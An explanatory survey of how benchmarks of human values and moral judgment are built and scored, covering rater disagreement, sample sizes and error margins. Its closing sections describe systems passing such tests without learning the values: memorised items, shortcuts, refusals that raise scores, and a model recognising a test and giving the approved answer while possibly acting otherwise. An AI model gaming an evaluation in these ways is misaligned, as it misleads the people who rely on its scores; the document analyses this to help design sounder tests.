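The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition compared two ways of scoring systems that predict human disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its four datasets, which cover sarcasm, irony, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. None is about moral values, but the scoring methods would work equally well for value benchmarks.

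In one task, teams predicted the share of raters who gave each answer. For unordered answers, the organisers scored predictions by Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute gaps between the predicted and actual shares, or twice the total variation distance.

Manhattan distance works badly for rating scales because it ignores how far apart the answers are. If every rater gives a sarcastic remark 5 out of 6, predicting that they all answer 4 and predicting that they all answer 1 both get the worst possible distance of 2. For scales, the organisers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, defines as the minimum work needed to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, predicting 4 gives a distance of 1, while predicting 1 gives a distance of 4.

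In the other task, teams predicted each rater's own answer. This can reveal errors that don't show up when predicting only the share of raters who gave each answer. If two raters say yes and two say no, a system that predicts the opposite answer for each rater still gets the shares right.

The systems did much better on some datasets than on others. For irony, the best system got 28.9% of the individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most common answer. That dataset had 506 raters, each of whom judged only a small part of it. For the sentence-inference items, from the VariErr NLI dataset described earlier, the best system got 12.4% wrong, compared with 34.5% for always predicting the most common answer. The same four people judged all of those items and explained their labels, so the systems had much more information about each rater.

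The three leading teams all predicted individual answers first and calculated the shares from them. The winning team found that examples of a rater's past answers helped greatly, while demographic details made almost no difference, which agrees with the PluriHarms results. Some teams with smaller models did benefit from knowing raters' nationality and ethnicity. Leonardelli and colleagues caution that every rater in the test data was also in the training data. The competition therefore didn't test whether a system could predict the answers of raters who weren't in its training data.

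Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, examined whether a model that has learned how answers split on some questions can predict the split on others. Jo trained a small language model on American opinion polls and tested it on polls it had not seen. On those polls, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13.

More than half of that improvement came from a single adjustment that made all the model's answers less certain, without teaching it anything about particular questions. This alone reduced the distance to 0.17. As with the Reddit dilemmas, overconfidence accounted for much of the mismatch. Training still helped beyond this adjustment. Training on one topic almost always improved predictions on the others, with some of the largest gains between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions.

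Training also had side effects. The model trained on polls did worse on a general-knowledge test. Another version, trained on answers from a quiz show that surveys 100 people, did better on that test but began telling jokes without their punchlines. Jo studied only one model, with about a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. His new questions also came from surveys of the same national population, so the study doesn't show whether a model could predict opinion in a country it had not been trained on.

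### Conflicts that these datasets don't record

The datasets record disagreement between people much better than conflict within one person:

| Dataset | People disagreeing | One person changing their answer | Having no clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Only in about 1,000 separate stories | No | No |
| TASTE | In the full scores, but not the 92 labels | Only after discussion | No, since scores must differ by two points |
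| PluriHarms | Yes, 100 people per request | Only through a few near-equivalent requests | Looks the same as a middling rating |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | Yes, about 32 people per dilemma | No | No |
| Community Alignment | Yes, where several people compared the same replies | No | Only if an explanation mentions it |
| Learning with Disagreements | Yes, usually about five people per item | No | Partly, since the inference data allows several labels |

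If each rater answers an item only once, researchers can't tell lasting disagreement between raters from wavering by individuals, however many raters there are. Asking raters to answer even a small share of the items again would help.

Circular preferences also can't be detected when people rate items on a numerical scale, because the ratings always put the items in some order. None of the datasets records what people do when a choice requires them to give something up, so none can show whether people's actual choices differ from their stated ones.

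The format can also create disagreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested a benchmark for chatbot conversations and found that raters struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. Forcing them to choose reduced agreement, so the researchers switched to asking whether each reply was reasonable. A dataset of forced choices would have recorded those raters as disagreeing, even though they thought both replies were reasonable.

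A dataset contains no answers from groups that the researchers didn't recruit. PluriHarms covers only people in the United States, and the Moral Dilemma Dataset covers only people who post on one English-language forum. Adding more people from the same source doesn't help if members of the missing group rarely join that source. Reweighting the answers by age or sex can correct for having too few older people, for example, but not for having none. It also can't correct for differences between older people who join online panels and those who don't.

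A dataset also loses positions that are missing from its list of answers. The Reddit forum allows five verdicts, but Russo and colleagues kept only the two that made up 98.6% of the comments. That loses little overall, though the rarer verdicts may matter more in particular dilemmas. In the wedding-dress example, a rater who would rather ask the bride how she feels about the dress has to choose between gentle honesty and praise, and her vote counts as support for the one she picks. Designers can find some missing positions by letting raters write their own answer before they see the list.

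## How many questions and raters a test needs

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated every request, while each label in TASTE is one researcher's opinion. Few designers can afford both many items and many raters per item. With 1,000 answers, a designer can get one rating on each of 1,000 items, or 20 ratings on each of 50.

The items are a sample of the situations a system might face, and the raters are a sample of the people whose values the test is about. A designer who drew different items or different people would get a different score, and statisticians call this variation sampling error.

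### Errors from items and errors from raters

Suppose a designer wants to know how harmful people find a certain kind of request on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and has the same raters judge every item. The requests differ in harmfulness with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 25 points. Some raters give higher numbers than others to everything, with a standard deviation of 15. Individual reactions to particular requests add variation with a standard deviation of 20. With N items and K raters, the typical error in the designer's average is

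√(25²/N + 15²/K + 20²/(N × K)).

With 100 items and 10 raters, the error is 5.4 points. Ten times as many items would lower it only to 4.8, because the same ten raters would be just as strict or lenient on the new items. Ten times as many raters would lower it to 2.9, but no number of raters could bring it below 2.5, because that much of the error comes from having only 100 items.

For a test that marks answers right or wrong, the standard error from the choice of items is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of right answers and N is the number of items. TASTE has 92 items, so for scores near 50% the standard error is √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points. The best model's score of 60% is therefore consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 70%. A margin of 5 points would require about 380 items, and a margin of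 2 points about 2,400.

The true margin may be wider. Some TASTE proposals appear in up to ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one proposal can get several items wrong at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formula can be badly wrong on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a system gets all 92 items right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though a system with a true accuracy of 97% would get a perfect score about 6% of the time. The margin also applies only to a system chosen in advance, because the top scorer among many systems is more likely to have been lucky.

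### How often three raters get the majority wrong

These margins take the labels as given, but a few raters can easily produce the wrong majority label. Suppose 60% of a population prefers gentle honesty about the wedding dress and 40% prefers praise. If a benchmark asks three people, the majority label is wrong when at least two of them prefer praise. The probability is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352.

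The label is therefore wrong about 35% of the time. More raters help slowly:

| Raters per item | Chance of the wrong majority label | Average error in the measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48 points |
| 3 | 35% | 23 points |
| 5 | 32% | 17 points |
| 11 | 25% | 12 points |
| 25 | 15% | 8 points |
| 101 | 2% | 4 points |

On an item that splits the population 90–10, three raters get the majority wrong only 3% of the time. On an item that splits it 60–40, it takes about 65 raters to bring the chance of a wrong label down to 5%. A designer with only three raters can't be sure which kind of item she has.

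On a test made up entirely of items that split the population 60–40, with each label set by the majority of three raters, a system that always gave the population's majority answer would score only 65%. Doubling the number of items would make that 65% more precise but would bring it no closer to 100%. Even with 1,000 raters per item, which would make nearly every label right, a score near 50% on a 92-item test would still have a margin of error of 10 points.

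Small groups of raters also give a poor idea of which items divide people. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 sentence pairs for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Disagreement among three raters correlated at only 0.44 with disagreement among all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten raters and 0.85 with 20.

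Kohli then trained models on answers from different numbers of raters. Training with 100 raters per item improved on training with majority labels, and three raters provided 81% of that improvement in predicting the share of people who would choose each answer. Three raters provided only 51% of the improvement in predicting which items people would disagree about. About ten raters were enough for most of the gain in predicting shares, while identifying the divisive items took 20 to 50. These numbers are for training a model, so they don't directly measure how many raters a test needs.

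### The Google and RIT simulations

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters. They call many items with few raters the forest and few items with many raters the tree. No existing dataset is large enough to try every combination, so they built a simulator.

The simulator generates rater answers from probability distributions fitted to a real dataset. It draws model A's answers from the same distributions, which makes A an ideal match for the raters. Model B's answers come from distributions with some error added, so the researchers know that B is worse. The simulator scores both models against the raters and measures the gap between their scores. It then randomly mixes the two models' answers to find how large a gap would arise by chance if the models were equally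 good. A test detects the difference if a gap at least as large as the measured one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

The team tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 answers and up to 500 raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, an account for general readers published in March 2026, describe the datasets:

- Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments labelled by 17,280 raters.
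- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, and the same 123 people rated all of them for safety.
- D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness.
- Jobs has 2,000 tweets about work, and five raters answered three questions about each.

The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to detect the difference and the best number of raters per item at that budget. Accuracy compares majority labels, while total variation distance compares the share of each answer.

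| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 answers, 1 rater | 1,000 answers, 120 raters |
| DICES | 1,000 answers, 1 rater | 500 answers, 80 raters |
| D3code | 2,500 answers, 2 raters | 1,000 answers, 140 raters |
| Jobs, point of view | 250 answers, 1 rater | 250 answers, 40 raters |
| Jobs, change of job | 500 answers, 100 raters | 250 answers, 240 raters |

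Korn and Welty conclude that designers often need more than ten raters per item rather than the usual one to five. They also say that about 1,000 answers in total can be enough if the designer divides them between items and raters in a way that suits the measure. Measuring accuracy took many raters only for the last Jobs question, which has 12 possible answers. With so many options, one person's answer is probably a poor guide to the most common answer.

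The small budgets call for some caution. On DICES, 500 answers at 80 raters per item cover only six conversations. Six items are enough in the simulation because the simulator adds errors to B regardless of an item's topic. A real system might handle questions about honesty well and questions about loyalty badly, which six items could easily miss. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one way of adding errors and did not check their results by collecting new data.

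Other simulations give much larger numbers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) modelled numerical ratings and scored systems by their average distance from the raters' mean. It found that even a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 answers.

### Why accuracy favours items and shares favour raters

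Suppose every item splits the population 60–40. System A gives the population's majority answer on 90% of the items, and system B does so on 80%. With one rater per item, 40% of the labels differ from the majority answer, so A scores 58% and B scores 56%. With three raters per item, the scores are 62% and 59%.

The extra raters widen the gap from 2 points to 3, a factor of about 1.5. But for the same money the designer can afford only a third as many items, so the sampling error grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Because the error grows more than the gap, she would do better to keep one rater per item. Wrong labels lower both systems' scores, but with enough items the better system still scores higher.

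Another reason is that the simulator draws as many answers from each model as from the raters, then compares the most common ones. With many answers per item, B's most common answer is usually right even though some of its individual answers are wrong, so B's accuracy approaches A's. In one set of simulations, Pandita and colleagues fixed the total at 2,500 answers. A beat B on accuracy in 86% of the runs with one rater per item, 56% with 25 and 23% with 250. With 250 raters per item there were only ten items, so many of the runs A didn't win were presumably ties.

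Extra items don't help in the same way when a test scores predicted shares. With one rater, the measured split on an item is always 100–0 or 0–100. A system that correctly predicts 60–40 is off by 0.4 when the rater chooses honesty and by 0.6 when the rater chooses praise, so its average error is 0.48. A system that predicts 100–0 is exactly right 60% of the time and off by 1 the other 40%, so its average error is 0.40. The overconfident system gets the better score, and adding items would make this wrong result more certain.

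With three raters, the correct prediction of 60–40 has an average error of 0.23, compared with 0.40 for a prediction of 100–0. But a prediction of 70–30 also has an average error of 0.23, so the test can't distinguish it from the correct one. With 25 raters, the average errors are about 0.08 for 60–40 and 0.12 for 70–30.

The choice of measure can matter even when two measures use the same distances. Homan and colleagues also counted the items on which A came closer to the raters than B did. If A is off by 0.10 on an item and B by 0.12, increasing A's error to 0.11 changes A's average error but not the winner. In their simulations, the count of wins benefited more from additional items, and the average error benefited more from additional raters.

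### Why single ratings gave more stable rankings

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends a single rating per item, which seems to contradict the advice to use more than ten raters. In this study of machine translation, professional translators marked the errors that 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems made in translating 181 documents, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three translators rated each translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing from these ratings.

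Stable ranking probability is the share of comparisons between two simulated studies in which every pair of systems that differed significantly in one study was in the same order in the other. For the same total number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

The two findings are compatible because the studies used human answers for different purposes. The translators graded each system's work, and the ranking depended only on the average grade over many documents, so one unusually harsh grade mattered little. In *Forest vs Tree*, the human answers are the reference standard, and total variation distance requires a good estimate of how people split on each item. When Pandita and colleagues scored accuracy instead, they also found that one or two raters worked best on most datasets.

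The translators were also trained professionals following detailed guidelines, and Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit non-experts. They only compared one rating with two, so their results don't show how well ten or twenty would have worked.

Having the same person grade every system's translation of a document is an inexpensive way to reduce the effect of harsh and lenient raters. In Riley and colleagues' English–German data, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations without grouping. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, as they acknowledge. If all the raters on a value benchmark came from one social group, repeated tests might agree closely while reflecting only that group's values.

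### Keeping track of who answered

The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treat each answer as if it came from a different person. In practice, most raters judge many items, and someone who finds one conversation unsafe may be strict about the others too. Pandita, Korn and colleagues accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026).

DICES suits such a study well because all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. The researchers repeatedly drew conversations and raters at random, allowing repeats, and kept each rater's answers together. For comparison, they drew raters separately for each conversation, which ignores any habits a rater carries from one conversation to the next. For Toxicity, whose raters each judged a batch of 20 comments, they kept the batches together.

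Tracking the raters increased the number of answers or raters needed in several cases:

| Dataset and measure | Ignoring raters' habits | Tracking each rater |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, average error in shares | 1,000 answers, 40 raters | 1,000 answers, 100 raters |
| Toxicity, average error in shares | 500 answers, 9 raters | 1,000 answers, 20 raters |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 answers, 1 rater | 2,500 answers, 1 rater |

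The best number for DICES could be higher than 100, since that was the most the researchers tried. These figures also depend on model B being much worse than model A, with 30% of its answers changed at random. When the researchers changed only 20%, the DICES test needed 2,500 answers to detect the difference by average error and couldn't detect it by accuracy even with 50,000.

A designer can reduce the effect of raters' habits by using different people for each item. In the earlier example of harmful requests, if the same ten raters judge every item, differences in their general strictness cause an error of 4.7 points. Using ten new raters for each of 100 items would reduce this to about half a point. But each person would then answer only one question, so the designer couldn't study individual consistency or predict a person's answers from their earlier ones.

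### Why subgroups need more people

The numbers so far are for a whole population. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the population, 100 randomly chosen raters will include only about ten of its members. If six of those ten choose gentle honesty, the 95% margin on that 60% is about 30 points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 100 members of the group, or 1,000 randomly chosen raters. Comparing two groups takes even more raters because both estimates contain error. Near a 60–40 split, a margin of 10 points on the difference requires about 185 people from each group for every item.

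Recruiting by group avoids paying for thousands of extra raters from the majority. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a dataset of AI-generated images for which 23 to 25 raters were recruited from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. These roughly 700 raters were paid $22.50 each, or about $16,000 in total. But each rater judged only about 50 images, so most images received a single answer from each group. Averaging over many images can therefore show that one group tends to see more harm than another, but not how a group's members split on a particular image.

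Averaging over items can also hide a disagreement between groups. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) simulated two comments on which men and women disagreed in opposite directions. When they pooled the answers to both comments, the men's answers looked like the women's. They therefore measure polarization (how far the answers form separate clusters) for each comment before averaging the results.

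Their measure needs at least three raters from each group on each comment, so five raters are too few for two groups because one group will have at most two. In samples from four datasets, including DICES and Toxicity, the estimates became steadier as the number of raters per comment rose to about 20 and improved little after that. Twenty raters are enough only to estimate an average over a whole dataset, and the method can't identify which comments the groups disagree on.

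Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 30 groups don't really differ from everyone else, separate tests at the usual 5% level will flag one or two on average. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use a stricter threshold to correct for this, but detecting a real difference then takes more raters.

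## How a small test can be passed without learning the values

Enough items and raters make a score precise, but a system can still score well without having learned what people value. It may be lucky, remember the answers, or rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. It may also exploit the scoring rule or recognise that the question is a test. Designers usually respond by adding items, keeping them secret, rewording them or scoring the answers differently, but each remedy addresses only some of these problems.

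### Picking the luckiest system

Suppose 20 systems that have learned nothing about people's values guess on a yes-or-no test of 100 items. Each scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best scores about 59% on average, because the highest of 20 random draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A single guessing system has a 4% chance of scoring 59% or more, but the chance that at least one of 20 does is about 60%. On the 92 items of TASTE, the best of 20 guessing systems would score about 60% on average, the same as the best model's actual score.

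A developer can produce the same effect alone by testing 20 versions of a system and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, where a few companies could test many versions privately and choose which one to list. In its simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, equivalent to winning 57% of votes on the site's scale. Choosing the best version is ordinary engineering, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it as if it were a fresh measurement.

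In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks in areas such as programming and customer service. For one of these, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 systems on each draw. They recorded how far each draw's winner scored above its own result on the full test. They then averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks in each draw.

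By this estimate, luck added 0.9 points to the 79.2% that the two tied leaders scored. Seven of the 13 rises in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check their correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winners' original scores were off by 2.38 points on average, and the corrected scores by 0.73. The same statistics apply to tests of moral values, though none of these benchmarks is one.

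Adding items reduces the inflation slowly, since halving it takes four times as many items. On a 1,000-item test, the best of 20 guessing systems would still score about 53% on average. Keeping the items secret doesn't help, because the luck comes from which items the designer chose. Secrecy can also fail completely if the designer reports a score after every attempt. On a 100-item test, a developer could change one answer at a time, watch whether the score rises or falls, and have the full answer key after about 100 attempts.

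Rewording the same scenarios makes a guessing system guess again, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a system that happens to be good at those particular scenarios. It is better to choose the winner on one set of items and report its score on another. If there are too few items to split, a correction like the one Xu and colleagues propose is the next best option.

### Memorised items

A system that has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 yes-or-no items and guesses the rest will score about 65%. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items get into training data. Developers collect text from the sites that host a benchmark and from blog posts and teaching materials that discuss it. They may also train on collections of questions that resemble the test, or deliberately include test items to raise a score. Paraphrases and translations can also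 reveal the answers. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that such leaks could invalidate benchmarks of moral values, on which models were already approaching the maximum score.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested whether language models had memorised items from four psychological questionnaires that researchers often give them, including one about values. They hid the most informative word in each item and asked 21 models to supply it. The models succeeded 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79%. Some of these words may be easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, and no model is known to have never seen the questionnaires, so there is none to compare against.

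The researchers also asked the models to write out each item, given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. On average, the models' versions were no closer to the real items than a general description of the trait would have been, but GPT-5's versions were much closer. The evidence of memorisation is therefore good for GPT-5 but weak for the average model.

Rewording can test whether a model is responding to what an item means. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of those scenarios and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four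 language models rated both sets. The table shows how the average ratings changed in four of the scenarios:

| Original act | Reworded to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "shave" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
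| Leaving children in a hot car for two hours | "two seconds" | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording a scenario moved people's average rating by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. One of the models, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. It matched people no better than the ordinary Llama 3.1 did, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.64.

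A model could get the high correlations seen on the original scenarios just by telling good acts from bad ones. People had rated 16 of the acts clearly good and 14 clearly bad, with none in between. Going by the published averages, a program that gave every good act one number and every bad act another would have had a 0.99 correlation with people's ratings. If it gave the same answers to the reworded scenarios, its correlation would have fallen to 0.52. The two GPT models did about as well on those scenarios, at 0.46 and 0.53, while Llama 3.1 and CENTAUR did somewhat better.

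These results don't prove that the models had memorised the scenarios, because a model that had never seen them but relied only on words such as "elder" and "beard" would make the same mistakes. Some of the new scenarios were bizarre, including one about an elderly mosquito, and a model might have taken "shave" for a misprint, although the instructions said that odd wording was not an error. The models are also old, and newer ones may notice such changes. Still, the results show that near-perfect agreement on familiar scenarios is poor evidence of how a system will judge slightly different ones.

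New, secret items prevent a system from passing by memorisation for as long as they stay secret, which is hard to guarantee because testing a company's model usually means sending the company the items. Rewording an existing item without changing its meaning only defeats word-for-word memory. Rewording it so that the right answer changes is a much stronger test, because a system that relies on the remembered answer will be wrong. Adding more items from the same public sources doesn't help, because the memorised share stays the same. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help either, since a remembered answer looks the same as one the system worked out.

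### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the scored answer without reflecting the value being tested. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items like the wedding-dress one, and the honest reply is correct in all of them and longer in 90. A system that always picks the longer reply will score 90% without assessing honesty. It will still score 90% if the designer adds 900 items written in the same way.

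An early example comes from *Moral Stories* (2020), a dataset of seven-sentence stories. Each gives a norm, a situation and a person's intention, then a moral and an immoral way of carrying out that intention, with the likely consequence of each. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024), a project for a course on AI alignment, tested a small language model trained on these stories. The model correctly labelled 99.55% of 2,000 test cases as moral or immoral. The consequences may have made this easy, since someone asked to write the result of an immoral act will usually describe something bad.

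Fitzgerald then made a contrast set, a set of items edited slightly to show what a model's answers depend on. The edits changed the right label in 188 stories. In one of them, a child who had been giving her classmates cigarettes now gave them candy cigarettes. The model's accuracy fell to 51.58%. Although guessing would give a similar score, the model must have changed its answer on about half of the items. If it had ignored the edits, it would have got almost every item wrong, because its old answers no longer applied. It did worst when Fitzgerald changed only the object involved, as with the cigarettes, and got six of 23 right.

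In another set, Fitzgerald kept the events the same but added a false verdict, for example that a man "behaves morally" by shooting someone who took his parking space. The model's accuracy on these items was 77%. Swapping the characters' names or genders caused no errors. Fitzgerald wrote the edits and chose the new labels, so other people might have disputed some of the labels. The model is also far weaker than current ones.

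*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that ties a value to a surface feature and then separates them. A model first sees examples of a user's choices between AI assistants. The user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. These choices fit both a user who cares about avoiding harm and one who likes formal language. The model must then predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

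The benchmark uses 11 values, among them justice, tradition and keeping one's word, and 20 pairs of features that people had judged shallow and neutral. Models saw 5, 20 or 40 examples before each question. Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, predictions followed the value 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. More examples made almost no difference. In three of five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the smaller one followed the value more often.

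The 30% is hard to interpret because the examples fit more than one explanation. A user who always chooses the formal assistant may simply like formality. The value and the feature always appear together, so more examples can't show which one the user prefers, and it isn't surprising that they didn't help. The people who checked the items had an easier task. When told which value a user preferred, they predicted the right assistant in 91% of 200 trials. They weren't asked to infer the preference from examples, so we don't know whether people would score above 50% on the models' task.

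In a follow-up experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to go by the underlying value, which removed any doubt about what the predictions should be based on, but the rate rose only to 33%. When they instead asked the models to reason step by step without that instruction, the rate fell to 25%, and the models' reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so their trouble seems to have been in working out the value from the choices.

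Text that has nothing to do with the question can also influence the answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed morally irrelevant passages before items from three existing benchmarks and found that they sometimes shifted models' judgments by 30% or more. Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, so a model that reacts to such passages isn't necessarily less human. But a high score on the items alone doesn't show how the model will judge the same cases within a longer conversation.

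Secret test items can still contain a shortcut if the same writers produced them in the same way as the public ones. The remedy is to write variants in which relying on the shortcut gives a different answer from applying the value, such as wedding-dress items in which the praise is longer than the honest reply. This works only for shortcuts the designer thinks of. Giving credit only when a system gets both versions of an item right can make these variants more effective. If the right answer differs between the two versions, a system that ignores the difference gets half the items right but none of the pairs.

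### Exploiting the scoring rule

A system may also do well because the scoring rule doesn't penalise its mistakes. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size choosing between options A and B. The model gets both groups backwards:

| | First group choosing A | Second group choosing A | Everyone choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 80% | 50% |
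| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The errors for the two groups are the same size but in opposite directions, so they cancel in the total and the model gets a perfect score. A model that had learned nothing and predicted 50–50 for both groups would also get a perfect total score, though it would be off by only 0.3 for each group. Scoring each group separately reveals both models' errors, if the designer has enough raters from each group and has chosen the groups that disagree.

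Predicting 50–50 on every item can score well on other tests too. If people's splits range evenly from 50–50 to 70–30, this prediction is off by only 0.1 on average. Much of the improvement in Jo's model on opinion polls came from similarly predicting more even splits regardless of the question. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a wide spread of answers may reflect a model's own uncertainty instead of real disagreement among people.

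When a benchmark is scored against majority labels, a system can do well by always giving the same answer. If 80% of the labels are "acceptable", a system that calls everything acceptable scores 80%. Balancing the labels lowers that score to 50%.

A model can score well on correlation without matching the size of people's ratings. If people rate four acts −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a model rates them −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation is 1, even though the model rates the worst act as barely wrong. In a study described in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), the average ratings from models and people correlated almost perfectly, but the models' ratings differed from people's on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. The average size of the errors would have revealed these differences.

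Refusals can also raise a score. VAL-Bench gives full marks to a model that refuses everything, and other tests leave refusals out of the calculation. Suppose a system would get all 70 easy items and half of the 30 hard ones right. It scores 85% if it answers everything, but 100% if it refuses the hard items and the designer drops them. Ashkinaze and colleagues dropped the 3% of replies that they couldn't read as a choice of either option. Even if all of those replies had followed the value, the rate would have risen only from 30% to 32%. Counting refusals as wrong would stop them from raising the score, but it would also penalise a system for declining a question that it shouldn't answer. Reporting the refusal rate beside the score avoids that penalty.

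*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a score that a model can't do well on by always giving the same answer. It measures how well models agree with people on 20 scenarios, and separately whether their judgments shift as people's do when the scenarios change. On assisted death, for example, people's judgments moved when the description emphasised the patient's agony, but most of the models' judgments didn't. The paper suggests that safety training had made their answers rigid. Such a model might agree with people on the original scenario and still miss something they care about.

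Adding items or keeping them secret wouldn't stop a system from exploiting any of these scoring rules, since the system doesn't need to know the items. Rewording the items helps against constant answers if it changes what people say. Otherwise the designer has to change the scoring rule. To check whether a rule needs changing, the designer can first run a few deliberately ignorant programs through the test, such as one that always gives the same answer, one that predicts an even split, and one that refuses everything. The rule needs changing if any of them does well.

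### Recognising the test

An essay in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter separates tests of what a system can do from tests of what it chooses to do, based on whether knowing about the test makes it easier to pass. Someone who knows that a question is testing their honesty can give the honest answer and behave differently when nobody is checking, whereas knowing that 17 × 24 is a test question doesn't help anyone work out the answer.

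The distinction matters less for a benchmark that asks a system to predict people's judgments. Even if the system recognises the test, it has to know what people would say, so a high score is evidence that it has learned something about their values. Taking the score as evidence of how the system will act is a problem, because giving the approved answer is easier than acting on it, as in the experiment where people kept more money than others had said they would.

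The essay's example is an item from ANIMA, a benchmark on animal welfare, in which someone planning a trip to Thailand can't decide between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary. The designers wanted it to look like an ordinary travel question, but in the essay's trial, a DeepSeek model began its written reasoning by noting that the user was probably looking for help with an ethical choice. The essay argues that a model can pass without suspecting a test. A web search suggests that people compare treks with sanctuaries almost only when arguing that sanctuaries are kinder, so a model that continues the familiar pattern will give the approved answer.

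This is one reply to one item, and we would want a good adviser to notice the ethical side of a travel question. The essay also reports that, among six models, those with higher ANIMA scores tended to do better on ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles. It suggests that both tests may reward guessing what the examiner wants. But stronger models do better on most tests for many reasons, and the essay itself calls the evidence weak.

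There is better evidence that models can tell what a question measures. Han and colleagues asked their 21 models which trait or value each questionnaire item was about, and the average score was 0.94 out of 1. On a questionnaire that covers five traits, guessing would give 0.2. They also asked the models to choose answers that would produce a particular score. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, while random answers would have missed by about two. A careful reader could do both tasks without having memorised the questionnaire. The results show that a model could present whatever values it was asked to, but not that models do so without being asked. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2026), Jung, Lutz and colleagues examined tests of sexism, racism and morality and concluded that tests designed for people need adapting before anyone uses them on models.

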